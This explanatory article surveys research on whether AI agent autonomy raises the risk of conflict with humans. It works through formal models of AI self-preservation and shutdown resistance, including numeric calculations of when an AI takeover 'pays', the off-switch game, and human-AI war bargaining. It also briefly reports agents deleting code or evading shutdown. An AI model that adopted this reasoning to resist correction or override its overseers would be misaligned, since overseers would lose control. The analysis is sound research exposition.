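# Whether greater AI autonomy increases the risk of conflict between AI systems and humans

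## What autonomy and conflict mean

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking a series of actions, usually with tools such as a web browser, a command line or a payment account. Agents became common products in 2025 and 2026. People use them to write and test software, answer customers and search the web, increasingly without supervision. Whether this makes conflict between AI systems and people more likely is disputed in AI safety, the field that studies how AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Part of the dispute arises because writers use "autonomy" for several properties and "conflict" for anything from competition over electricity to war.

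"Agent" has no agreed definition either. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) contrasts the definitions of two leading developers. OpenAI's is based on accomplishing tasks independently for a user, and Anthropic's on a model directing its own process and use of tools. Both definitions include some autonomy, so comparing agents with ordinary chatbots mixes a difference in autonomy with a difference in tools.

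### Three senses of autonomy

Latitude is how much a system may do without a person's approval. An email assistant has little latitude if it only drafts replies for its owner to send, and more if it may send them itself. Horizon is how far ahead a system plans and how long it works unattended. Answering one question in seconds takes a short horizon, while planning a family holiday, watching fares for a week and rebooking after a cancelled flight takes a long one. Independence is how well a system could keep running, recover and spread without human help. A robot vacuum cleaner that finds its own charging dock has a little independence, but it still relies on someone to pay for the electricity.

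The three can vary separately. An agent may work for days on a software project, with permission to run any command, and still depend wholly on its owner's servers and passwords. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) write in *Self-Sovereign Agent* that even today's long-running agents need computing power and access supplied by a human operator, who can end them by stopping the process or revoking the credentials. Their paper concerns the opposite case, an agent that earns money, buys its own computing and copies itself to new machines, so that no single actor can easily shut it down. Simpler machines can also act on their own with little or no planning. A thermostat switches on the boiler without human approval but does no planning, and a computer worm spreads without human help but does almost none.

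*The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes self-directedness, or freedom from outside control, from self-sufficiency, the ability to take care of oneself, and points out that neither guarantees the other. For example, NASA's engineers managed the early Mars rovers in detail because a failure would have cost so much, although the rovers could have done more alone. The paper uses "self-sufficiency" to cover both skill at a task and upkeep, but for questions about conflict these need to be treated separately, since even a superb chess program can't run without a power supply.

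Some writers use "autonomy" partly to describe where a system's goals come from. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) adopts a three-level scale from 1990. At the first level a system achieves objectives set by others, at the second it adapts to changes around it, and at the third it develops its own objectives. The source of a system's goals matters a great deal to conflict, but it is separate from what the system is permitted to do. Whether a system develops its own goals or follows goals set by others, it may have complete latitude or none.

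### Levels of autonomy

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) ranks an agent's autonomy by the role that remains for its user. It illustrates five levels with one example, in which a user wants to understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States and the agent has the same model and tools at every level.

At level 1 the user is an operator, who plans the research and calls on the agent for a summary or a search query. At level 2 the user is a collaborator, who shares a plan and divides the work with the agent and can take over any part of it. At level 3 the agent plans and carries out the research itself and consults the user about preferences and direction. At level 4 the user is an approver, and the agent contacts them only when it meets an obstacle, such as a login screen, or reaches a consequential step. At level 5 the user is an observer,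 who receives a finished report and can only read the agent's activity log or press an emergency off-switch.

This scale mostly measures latitude. Horizon also increases somewhat with level, since the upper levels involve long stretches of unattended work. The scale does not measure independence, since even the level 5 agent has a working off-switch.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) applied the scale to 30 agents on the market. It rated agents that operate a web browser at levels 4 and 5. Agents that companies build on business platforms often ran at levels 3 to 5 once deployed. On six of these products, an event such as a new email could start an agent, which then worked without human involvement. Five of the 30 gave users no easy way to intervene between sending a request and getting the result.

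Other scales combine these senses of autonomy. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) ranks systems from those that only respond to direct prompts to those that can acquire resources, create sub-agents or modify their own deployment. The lower levels concern permission and the top level is close to independence, so a system can rank higher because it has more permission or because it is more independent. Bradshaw and colleagues objected to single scales partly because a machine can be low in self-sufficiency but high in self-directedness. They also cited a task force that had advised the US Department of Defense to abandon the debate over levels of autonomy.

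### Autonomy, capability and alignment

Capability is how well a system can do tasks, regardless of what its owner permits. Alignment is how far its behaviour serves the people it affects. Casper, Mindermann and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, illustrate that autonomy and capability are separate properties. A robotic lawn mower has high autonomy and little intelligence. AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, is highly capable in that one domain and has no autonomy. A future self-driving car that outperformed every human driver would have high levels of both, but they rate its risk of escaping human control as negligible because it could only drive. They expect systems that combine autonomy, intelligence and a broad range of abilities to be the hardest to control.

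Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, similarly separates alignment, capability and independence in a formal model of mutualism, a relationship in which both parties do better than they would without each other. Alignment is the weight that the AI's payoff gives to human welfare. Capability is how much the AI achieves toward its goal with each unit of resources. Independence is the fraction of that productivity it keeps when humans receive too little to sustain their labour, institutions and infrastructure. An AI can therefore be extremely capable and still depend entirely on humans. Mohseni expects independence to rise with capability, but states that this is an assumption rather than a result of the model.

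Alignment and latitude also affect the risk of conflict in different ways. According to *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 tools available to agents, the language model determines an agent's tendency to misbehave, and the tools determine whether that tendency becomes harmful action. An agent that can only reason may deceive its user but cannot itself move the user's money. On this view, latitude lets an existing tendency do damage but doesn't create a new one. Independence could affect the risk differently, by changing what an AI stands to gain from opposing people.

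### What counts as conflict

In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) define conflict broadly, as any outcome of a mixed-motive setting that falls short of the Pareto frontier. A setting is mixed-motive when the parties' interests partly overlap and partly clash. An outcome falls short of the Pareto frontier when another possible outcome would be better for at least one party and worse for none. By this definition, two neighbours who spend more on lawyers than the disputed strip of land is worth are in conflict, and so are fishing fleets that empty a shared sea. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that other writers use the word more narrowly.

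The definition counts only wasteful outcomes as conflict, so a low risk of conflict doesn't guarantee that people do well. If an AI instantly took control of everything without destroying or losing anything, any change that helped humans would make the AI worse off. The outcome would therefore lie on the frontier and would not count as conflict. Mohseni makes the related point that a peaceful bargain can be efficient and acceptable to both sides and still leave humans worse off than if the two had never met.

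Conflict between humans and AI systems has three levels of severity. The mildest is competition for resources such as electricity, computing time, land or money. The next is resistance to human decisions, as when a system hides what it is doing, works around a restriction or evades a shutdown. The most severe is violence. Evidence about one level is a poor guide to the next. For example, an agent that disables its monitor has resisted human control but has not injured anyone.

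Accidents are a separate category from conflict. Casper and colleagues recount that an AI agent deleted a software company's entire codebase in July 2025. A mistake like this is conflict only if the agent was pursuing something its users opposed.

### Payoffs and equilibria

Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others do, makes these ideas precise. A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for one party, judged by that party's own goals. An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no party can gain by changing only its own choice. Each cell in the table below lists the payoff to humans first and the payoff to an AI second. The numbers are invented for illustration.

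| | AI cooperates | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Humans attack** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in the *Virginia Law Review* that, under present law, humans and AIs will probably face a prisoner's dilemma in which each side's best move is to permanently disempower or destroy the other, even though the fight would be very damaging. In a simple example of a prisoner's dilemma, humans get 3 by cooperating and 4 by attacking if the AI cooperates, but 0 by cooperating and 1 by attacking if the AI attacks. Attacking is better for humans either way, and the same holds for the AI. The only equilibrium is therefore mutual attack, which gives each side 1, although both would prefer the 3 they would each get from mutual cooperation.

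The table shows a mixed-motive game because the total payoff ranges from 6 to 2, and fighting destroys something both sides could have shared. In a zero-sum game such as chess, one side's gain is always the other's loss, so no outcome wastes anything and the two sides have nothing to bargain over.

Autonomy can change the payoffs. Suppose each side's payoff for attacking a cooperative opponent fell from 4 to 2, because humans would lose the AI's services and the AI would lose the servers that people maintain. Mutual cooperation would then be an equilibrium, since neither side could improve on its payoff of 3 by attacking alone. Mutual attack would also remain an equilibrium, so peace would be possible but not certain. An AI that could maintain its own servers would lose less by attacking, so its payoff for attacking a cooperative opponent would rise back toward 4.

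### Holding capability and goals fixed

The causal question is whether giving one of two systems with the same capability and goals more latitude, a longer time horizon or more independence makes conflict with humans more likely. Such pairs are rare outside a laboratory. Casper and colleagues report that the most advanced systems have become more autonomous, general and intelligent, and that their involvement in crimes such as automated cyberattacks has increased at the same time. Any of those three changes could be responsible for the increase in crime, and so could the growing number of users.

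Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) illustrates the difficulty with records from Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of uninterrupted run length nearly doubled, from under 25 minutes to over 45, while the median stayed at around 45 seconds. Run length is a poor gauge of autonomy, because a more capable model finishes the same job sooner, while users who trust it assign bigger jobs. The growth was smooth rather than jumping with each new model, which Anthropic reasonably takes as a sign that capability was not the only cause. But inside the company, skill rose as supervision fell. The agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

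People also don't decide at random how much latitude to grant. New users let Claude Code act without manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience do so in over 40%. If people loosen control mainly where a system has behaved well, high-latitude systems will look safer in the records than they would if everyone loosened control at once. Task difficulty may have the opposite effect, because complex tasks get less supervision and have more ways to go wrong. Among outside firms that build on Anthropic's models, a human had some involvement in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones.

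Latitude can at least be tested separately from capability. Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, which means that a developer can keep the model, tools and task the same and change only which actions need approval. The measure they propose doesn't separate the two as well. It rates an agent by the least user help it needs to pass a set of tasks, so a more capable model could earn a higher level with no change in its permissions. A well-known figure from METR, an independent evaluator, can be misread in a similar way. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds half the time on tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. This describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the model runs or how long anyone would let it run.

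Independence is the hardest of the three to study directly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (February 2026) found that certain laboratory settings were the only places where AI systems had shown they could keep operating despite attempts to shut them down. Most of what researchers can say about highly independent systems therefore rests on theory.

### What each kind of evidence can show

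Models of a single decision-maker can show when resisting humans would serve an AI's goal, often because staying switched on helps with almost any goal, but not whether real systems have such goals. Bargaining models add the human side and can explain why two parties fight when both would gain from peace, but their results depend on the payoffs the modeller chooses. Ecological and evolutionary models trace which kinds of AI spread and what they displace, and can produce a bad outcome without assuming hostile intent. Their rules of growth and inheritance come from biology and may fit poorly with products that companies design and withdraw.

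Experiments on AI models come closest to testing whether autonomy causes conflict, because a researcher can change one permission and keep everything else the same. But the scenarios are artificial, and Casper and colleagues warn that a model may detect a test and hide misaligned behaviour during it. Records of systems in use avoid the artificial setting, but in them autonomy and capability vary together, which makes their effects hard to separate. These records are also incomplete. Anthropic sees only the traffic of its own models, relies on one of those models to classify it, and often cannot tell a real financial trade from a simulated one. Even a complete record would cover only the systems that people have so far chosen to deploy, and nearly all of those still run on computers that someone other than the AI pays for.

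## When a single AI system would gain by resisting humans

An AI system that can pursue its goal only while it is running could have a reason to resist shutdown, even if it doesn't fear death or dislike people. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that even systems with harmless goals could behave harmfully, because advanced systems would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources. Survival and resources are instrumental goals, which an agent seeks because they help with almost any other goal. For example, a robot fetching coffee can't deliver it if someone turns it off, and a fuller battery helps whether the robot is fetching coffee or post.

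But an agent won't necessarily pursue everything that would be useful to it. Gallow notes in *Instrumental Divergence* that becoming a billionaire would help with most people's goals, but few people try because it would take so much time and they would probably fail. Thorstad (2026) adds in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that most people want money, far fewer would rob a bank for it, and hardly anyone seeks permanent control over humanity. The argument that an AI would come into conflict with people therefore depends on how much it would gain by resisting them and what the drawbacks would be.

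### A theorem about staying switched on

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, expressed the idea of instrumental goals mathematically. They used Markov decision processes, models in which an agent's actions affect which state of the world comes next. A reward function represents the agent's goal by giving every state a number. Turner and colleagues asked which actions would be best under most reward functions.

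Suppose a household robot can let its owner shut it down, which leads to one lasting outcome, or stay on and choose among three others: a clean kitchen, a painted fence or a weeded garden. If its preferences rank the four outcomes at random, shutdown comes first a quarter of the time. The rest of the time, the robot does better by staying on, even though it doesn't value survival for its own sake.

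The theorem generalises this count. It compares each reward function with its permutations, which give the same rewards to different states. If the options after one action include a relabelled copy of the options after another, then, under certain conditions on the environment, at least as many permutations favour the first action as favour the second. "Most" here means at least half of the permutations, so the theorem does not show that nearly all goals favour staying on. The result about shutdown applies to agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. For such an agent, shutdown is a single state it can never leave, while staying on usually gives access to many states where it could settle. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions favour avoiding the ghosts, even though few resemble the game's real scoring.

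Even in this setting, the robot's incentive to stay on depends on how far ahead it plans. Suppose it must pass through a hallway before it can start any of its three jobs. A robot that counts only the reward at the next step compares the hallway with shutdown, and if rewards are random, each is better half the time. A patient robot compares the three jobs with shutdown, so the share of goals that favour staying on rises from a half to three quarters.

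The theorem describes optimal policies, the best possible behaviour for a given reward function, but trained systems rarely behave optimally. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the result to many other decision procedures, including any that depends only on the expected utility of outcomes. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) notes that the prediction holds for learned behaviour only insofar as that behaviour optimises the reward used in training. Training may instead produce a collection of habits that maximises nothing in particular. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that these arguments assume an agent with one overriding goal, whereas humans and other evolved agents have no single utility function. An agent with many goals might still benefit from staying switched on, but a commitment to following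 instructions could outweigh that benefit.

Thorstad offers some evidence that language models have such competing commitments. When asked to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, GPT-4o refused to give people tumours to speed up the research. This is weak evidence, because a model can describe the right choice but fail to make it when it has something to lose. Experiments that give a model a real opportunity to avoid shutdown are a better test.

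### How well random goals predict behaviour

The three-quarters figure depends on how the modeller divides up the outcomes. Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. The theorem then implies that most reward functions favour entering Dreamland. If the household robot's shutdown state were split into nine different dreams, 9 of the 12 outcomes would be on the shutdown side, and three quarters of rankings would favour shutdown. Thorstad concludes that either designers could remove the danger by offering agents a Dreamland, or a sophisticated agent would recognise that dreaming is much like being off. The second answer is more plausible, but it implies that counting states is not a good way to estimate how likely a real system is to resist.

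Designers also don't choose goals at random, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge. Thorstad compares an AI with a person who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make the person a robber, but this doesn't show that the person was ever close to becoming one. Similarly, the number of possible reward functions that favour resistance is weak evidence about which goals a particular training process will produce.

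Gallow assumes, for the sake of argument, that a superintelligent agent named Sia has desires drawn at random from all possible desires. Rationality biases Sia toward choices that leave less to chance, toward keeping her current desires, and toward choices that allow more choices later. But Gallow finds no better than even odds that she will choose to promote her own survival or acquire resources. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes the bias toward keeping her desires, arguing that rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

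The household robot example shows how Gallow's result fits with the theorem: survival helps the robot only to the extent that it brings useful choices. In three quarters of rankings, the robot does better by staying on because it can then choose its favourite of three outcomes. If one of those three were picked at random instead, shutdown would be as likely to be better than their average as worse.

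In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends part of the original claim against both critics. Tarsney measures an agent's power by the range of lotteries it can bring about, where a lottery is a set of outcomes with a probability for each. If one position offers every lottery that another does, plus some extra ones, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the first position. Survival roughly meets this condition, because an agent that stays on could do nothing and get much the same result as shutting down. If the extra lotteries extend the range in every direction, as more money or computing power might, the agent is almost certain to prefer that position and would give something up or take some risk to reach it.

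However, most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can both rank every pair of positions and predict what random agents will choose. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out any one of them and leaves the other nine equally likely. A second position lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 3 in 12, with a 1 in 12 chance for each of the others. An agent that is happy with everything except one outcome prefers the first position, because it can rule that outcome out, whereas the second position leaves at least a 1 in 12 chance of it. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers the second position, which gives it a 25% chance of getting that outcome, compared with 11% in the first.

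Near-absolute power is the main exception. The ability to bring about almost any outcome is useful for almost any goal, so instrumental goals are more useful for predicting what an AI will do if it has a good chance of total control than if it has powerful rivals. Tarsney leaves open what happens when an AI has only a limited chance of success and would lose a great deal if it failed.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) argues, without relying on random goals, that the human ability to override an AI is a disadvantage to the AI whatever its goal. It derives this from premises about the agent's persistence. The argument implies that the AI has an incentive to escape human control but, as the paper concedes, doesn't establish how strong that incentive is. An agent that would gain very little by escaping might not find the attempt worthwhile.

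### When takeover pays

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) quantifies this incentive. In the paper's model, an AI earns a reward of 1 at every step while it operates. If it complies with human control, it faces a fixed chance of permanent shutdown at each step, after which it earns nothing. It can instead take over, which always succeeds and ends the risk of shutdown. Taking over incurs a one-time penalty, and the AI loses the reward for the step in which it acts.

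A discount factor between 0 and 1 measures how much the AI values the future. At 0.99, a reward one step away is worth 99% as much as the same reward now. Suppose the chance of shutdown is 1% per step. Each further step of compliance is then worth 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801 times the one before, because the AI discounts the reward and may be shut down before receiving it. Compliance is worth 1 + 0.9801 + 0.9801² + … = 1/(1 − 0.9801), or about 50.25. Takeover is worth 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 99, minus whatever the AI loses by taking over. The AI therefore gains by taking over if that loss is less than 48.75, or nearly 49 steps' worth of reward.

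With a discount factor of 0.9 and the same risk of shutdown, takeover is worth at most 9 and compliance is worth 9.17, so the AI does better by complying even if taking over involves no losses. Only the discount factor has changed, so the difference comes from how much weight the AI gives to future rewards. At this level of risk, the AI gains from a takeover without losses only if its discount factor is above about 0.91.

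The table applies Saklakov's formula to four cases.

| Discount factor | Chance of shutdown per step | Value of compliance | Value of a free takeover | Highest cost at which takeover pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1% | 50.25 | 99 | 48.75 |
| 0.99 | 0.1% | 90.99 | 99 | 8.01 |
| 0.9 | 10% | 5.26 | 9 | 3.74 |
| 0.9 | 1% | 9.17 | 9 | Never pays |

The exact cut-off depends on the lost first step. If takeover involved no loss, it would be worth 100 to the patient AI and 10 to the impatient one. Both would gain, the patient AI by 49.75 and the impatient one by 0.83. A short horizon therefore makes takeover much less attractive, but rules it out only if takeover involves a loss that outweighs the small gain.

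The discount factor represents how much weight an AI gives to later rewards, but "horizon" can also mean how long an agent runs. An agent could work unattended for a week while choosing each action for its immediate result, although designers who want it to finish long projects have a reason to make it plan ahead.

A bounded goal also limits the incentive to resist, but not if its end point is far enough away. In Gallow's example, Sia's only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, and hoarding resources would delay the delivery. Saklakov's model gives a similar result for short tasks. If the AI doesn't discount future rewards, the chance of shutdown is 1% per step, and takeover carries no penalty, then compliance is worth 9.56 and takeover 9 in a ten-step task. In a hundred-step task, compliance is worth 63.4 and takeover 99.

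A higher chance of shutdown can strengthen an AI's motive to resist. In Saklakov's model, reducing that chance from 1% to 0.1% per step lowers the highest cost of resisting that the patient AI would accept from 48.75 to about 8, because compliance becomes safer. But the model fixes the chance in advance, whereas real operators are more likely to shut down a system that misbehaves. An AI that could lower its chance of shutdown by behaving well would have a further reason to comply.

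The least realistic assumption is that takeover always succeeds. If a failed attempt leaves the patient AI with nothing, an attempt that uses no resources is worth 99 multiplied by its chance of success. That exceeds the 50.25 from compliance only if the chance is above about 51%. If the attempt uses resources worth 20 whether or not it succeeds, the chance must be above about 71%. Greater capability or greater latitude could raise the chance of success, for example if the AI already has administrator access to the computers it runs on. Monitoring and restricted access lower it, even if they leave the AI's goals unchanged.

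The model also assumes that the AI doesn't need people at all and would earn as much after a takeover as before. If it could earn only half as much without people to maintain its hardware, even a takeover that was certain to succeed and caused it no losses would be worth 49.5, slightly less than compliance.

### What the model claims about other results

Saklakov concludes that a misaligned AI has a positive incentive to take over under almost all reward functions, which is a stronger claim than these numbers support. In this model, an AI is misaligned if its reward function includes no penalty for harming or disempowering people. Two of the cases in the table come from Saklakov's own worked examples, and in both, a misaligned AI should comply if the cost is high enough. Saklakov also describes a short-sighted AI, with a discount factor of 0.5, that would not take over even with a 50% chance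 of shutdown at each step.

The stronger conclusion rests on an inaccurate account of earlier work. Saklakov credits Turner and colleagues with proving that the optimal policy for a randomly drawn reward function "almost surely" avoids shutdown, a phrase that in probability theory means with probability 1. The original theorem guarantees only that at least half of each reward function's permutations favour avoiding shutdown, and in the household robot example, a quarter of rankings favour being off. Saklakov also attributes a proof about random reward functions to *The Off-Switch Game*, which contains no such proof.

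Saklakov then adds a human player, who can trust the AI or shut it down first, while the AI can cooperate or fight. He concludes that peace can be an equilibrium if the AI would lose by taking over, but not if it would gain or break even. This is correct if the AI would gain, because it would then fight a human who trusted it. But an AI that would break even gains nothing by switching from cooperation to fighting, so mutual cooperation is still an equilibrium under the standard definition.

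Saklakov also calls striking first the human's dominant strategy, meaning the best choice whatever the AI does. In the paper's payoff table, however, humans do better by trusting an AI that cooperates than by striking first. The table also leaves unclear whether mutual attack is an equilibrium, because it gives the AI's payoff in that case only as "low". If fighting a human who strikes first is worse for the AI than a quiet shutdown, then in every combination of choices, one side would gain by changing its choice.

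The two-player model still shows that good incentives may not be enough to prevent conflict. Even if the AI would lose by taking over, humans who wrongly expect an attack have a reason to strike first, and an AI that expects them to strike may have a reason to fight. In this model, neither side can offer the other a deal, as they can in bargaining models. Humans may also find it hard to check the AI's incentives. Saklakov cites proofs that finding the best plan can require infeasible amounts of computation when an agent sees only part of its situation. These proofs concern the hardest cases, so a particular system could be easier to check.

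### The off-switch game

An AI with a different kind of goal can have a reason to keep its off switch working. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that wants whatever its human user wants but is unsure what that is. The robot can take an action immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the user can allow the action or switch the robot off. Shutdown has a value of 0 in the model, whether the robot or the user chooses it.

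Suppose a household assistant is considering throwing out a box of old papers. There is a 60% chance that its owner would be glad, which is worth +10, and a 40% chance that the papers matter, which makes throwing them out worth −10. If the assistant acts alone, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it asks an owner who always judges correctly, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the owner allows the good action and stops the bad one. An assistant that disabled its off switch would lose this useful information from its owner. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never does worse by deferring to a perfectly rational person than by acting alone, and does strictly better if it thinks the action could be either good or bad.

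The advantage of asking shrinks if the owner makes mistakes. If the owner stops 10% of good actions and allows 10% of bad ones, the expected value of asking falls from 6 to 5. At 40% it falls to 2, no better than acting alone. In this example, the assistant should defer only if the owner is wrong less often than its own best guess would be. An assistant that was 90% sure the papers were rubbish would defer only to an owner who was wrong less than 10% of the time.

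Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic pattern of error, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, and find a similar balance. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car has fairly good information about what it should do, and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving, so giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) also describes the opposite danger, that a robot too uncertain about what people want will keep asking and be of little use.

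This result is consistent with Saklakov's because the two models give the AI different goals. Saklakov's misaligned AI maximizes only its own stream of reward, so a human decision to shut it down gives it no information relevant to its goal. Uncertainty about what people want would not make that AI defer unless its goal also depended on what they want. The off-switch game gives the robot such a goal, so if it correctly judges that a person is about to make a mistake, overriding them serves that person's interests. The danger is that an overconfident robot, wrongly sure of what people want, has the same reason to override them.

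Designers can't solve this by making a system as uncertain as possible. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, extra uncertainty strengthened the robot's incentive to wait but, past a certain point, made it less valuable to the user. The loss was larger when the robot had more actions to choose from, so using uncertainty to secure deference reduces the value of a general-purpose agent more than that of a machine with a few simple functions.

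The game also assumes that the robot can learn what the human wants only from the human's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that a robot with other sources might disable its switch, gather the information itself and then decide. Suppose the household assistant could search its owner's emails and learn whether the papers matter, with a 5% chance of error. Acting on the search would be worth 5.5, while asking an owner who errs 20% of the time would be worth 4. An assistant that works unattended for longer has more opportunities to find such evidence, and so needs its owner's answer less.

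## Why humans and AI might fight instead of bargaining

An AI that would gain by overpowering people might gain even more by making a deal with them. Countries on the brink of war are in a similar position. War destroys things the two sides could keep by settling their dispute in advance, so both should prefer to settle. In *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why they sometimes fight anyway.

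### When a deal is better than fighting

Suppose humans and an AI are dividing resources worth 1. If they fight, humans have a 0.6 chance of winning everything, the AI has a 0.4 chance, and each side loses 0.1 whoever wins. Humans can expect 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 from fighting, and the AI can expect 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. These payoffs are the disagreement point, or what each side gets if bargaining fails. Any deal that gives humans between 0.5 and 0.7 and the AI the rest is better for both sides than fighting.

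The two sides can make a deal without sharing any goals, but its terms depend on their relative strength rather than on fairness. If humans had only a 0.2 chance of winning, they would do better to accept a 0.15 share of what is at stake than to fight, given the losses that fighting would cause.

Fearon found essentially two reasons why rational parties might still fail to agree. The first is that each side has private information about its own strength. Suppose humans still put their chance of winning at 0.6, but the AI puts it at 0.35. Fighting costs each side 0.1, so the AI expects 0.65 − 0.1 = 0.55 from war and will concede at most 0.45. Humans insist on at least 0.5, so no deal exists. If the AI had put the human chance at 0.45, a deal that gave humans between 0.5 and 0.55 would still have been possible. In this example, bargaining fails only if the two estimates differ by more than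 0.2, the combined cost of fighting. The parties could try to compare what they know, but each can get better terms by exaggerating its strength, so neither can take the other's word.

The other reason is a commitment problem, in which a deal that would help both sides fails because one side cannot credibly promise to keep it later. Suppose the resources produce 1 in each of eleven periods. A war in the first period permanently decides who owns them and reduces each side's payoff by 0.1 per period. Humans who fight immediately can expect 0.5 per period, or 5.5 in total. If they wait, their chance of winning falls to 0.2 for the ten later periods, and the AI can limit them to 0.1 per period, which is all they could then get by fighting. Even if the AI let them have everything in the first period, waiting would yield at most 1 + 10 × 0.1 = 2. If humans were much better negotiators than the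 AI, they could get 0.3 in each later period, but their total of 4 would still be less than 5.5.

Both sides would do better under a permanent 60–40 split than in an immediate war. Humans would get 6.6 instead of 5.5, and the AI would get 4.4 instead of 3.3. But once the AI was stronger, it could expect 0.7 per period from fighting, so humans have no reason to trust its promise to accept 0.4.

The speed of the change matters as much as its size. Suppose the human chance of winning fell from 0.6 to 0.2 in ten equal steps. The AI could then avoid war by giving humans 0.9 of the first period's resources, 0.82 of the second's and so on, down to 0.1 of the last's. Humans would receive 5.5 periods' worth of resources in total, as much as they could expect from war. The AI would also receive 5.5, compared with the 3.3 it could expect from war.

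### What makes AI hard to bargain with

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Simon Goldstein argues that both problems would be unusually severe between humans and AI. He considers AI systems that have roughly human-level power, reason strategically and have goals that conflict with people's. He leaves out far stronger systems, which would have little reason to bargain because they would lose so little by fighting. Goldstein focuses mainly on capability and does not distinguish latitude, horizon and independence, so the links to autonomy suggested here are inferences from his argument.

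**AI capabilities are hard to measure.** A system's score on a multiple-choice test doesn't translate into its chance of winning a war. Humans and AI systems have never fought a war, and one might be a contest for control of computer networks, in which many familiar weapons would be useless. AI systems can also behave unpredictably in situations unlike those developers tested them in. Giving a system more latitude would probably add to the uncertainty by exposing it to more of these situations, although it would also create a longer record of its behavior. A longer horizon makes testing slower and more expensive. Independence is especially hard to measure, because a realistic test would have to let a system try to survive without human support.

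Uncertainty alone doesn't prevent a deal. As Goldstein acknowledges, two sides that find the outcome of a conflict equally hard to predict might still agree on the odds.

AI systems are hard to interpret because their strategies emerge from training instead of being written by developers. People therefore have limited insight into how a system will pursue its goals. More latitude doesn't change this, but a longer horizon might make it worse, because a harmful plan could consist of many steps that each look harmless. Independence could make it much worse, since a system running on its own computers could refuse to let anyone inspect it.

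**Different ways of analysing information.** Humans and AI systems might draw different conclusions from the same evidence. Goldstein also expects people to be overconfident, because many think of AI as a tool that could never fight back. In the example above, people who were certain of winning would demand at least 0.9 of the resources, but an AI that put their chance at 0.6 would concede at most 0.7, so the two sides could not agree on a split. Autonomy has no obvious effect on this problem, except that an independent system that learned mainly from its own experience might gradually start to reason less like people.

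The balance of power between humans and AI could shift suddenly, because AI systems improve with more data and computing power, sometimes gain abilities abruptly, and increasingly help to build their successors. Goldstein fears that people who expect to become weaker will attack first, or that an AI will expect this and strike before they do. He compares this with Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which was meant to stop Iraq from developing nuclear weapons. Some deals would also shift power, such as an AI accepting an off switch, which would weaken it in every later negotiation, or winning a limited right to improve itself, which would strengthen it.

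All three kinds of autonomy could make this worse. Giving an agent control of a power grid would immediately increase its power, even if its capability stayed the same. Independence could cause an even larger shift, because people could no longer threaten to stop maintaining the AI's servers. A longer horizon gives the side that is losing power more reason to attack early, but gives the side that is gaining power more reason to wait. If humans in the eleven-period example cared about only one later period, fighting immediately would yield 1 and waiting could yield up to 1.1, so they could do better by waiting.

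**Missing focal points and enforcement.** A focal point is an option people choose without discussion because it stands out. For example, if people win a prize when they all name the same positive number, they tend to choose 1. Goldstein, drawing on the economist Thomas Schelling, argues that countries limit wars similarly, by stopping at a shoreline or refusing to use poison gas. In his example, each side gets 0.4 from a limited war and 0.1 from a total war. A side that fights without limits against a restrained opponent gets 0.3, and the opponent gets nothing. So a side does best by showing restraint only if it expects the other to do the same.

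A war between humans and an AI might be hard to limit, because the AI might have no civilians or cities for humans to spare in return for sparing theirs, and its data centres might be inside human cities. This is a better explanation of why a war might escalate than of why it would start. Letting an AI act without human approval could speed up escalation, since waiting for approval slows decisions down. Independence could slow escalation if it gave the AI territory of its own to protect. Goldstein suggests giving AI systems a physical state, perhaps in Antarctica, but this would also make them more powerful.

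A formal peace treaty would be hard to enforce. As Salib and Goldstein point out in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a successful attack would leave no court where the victim could sue.

### Replacing one war with many trades

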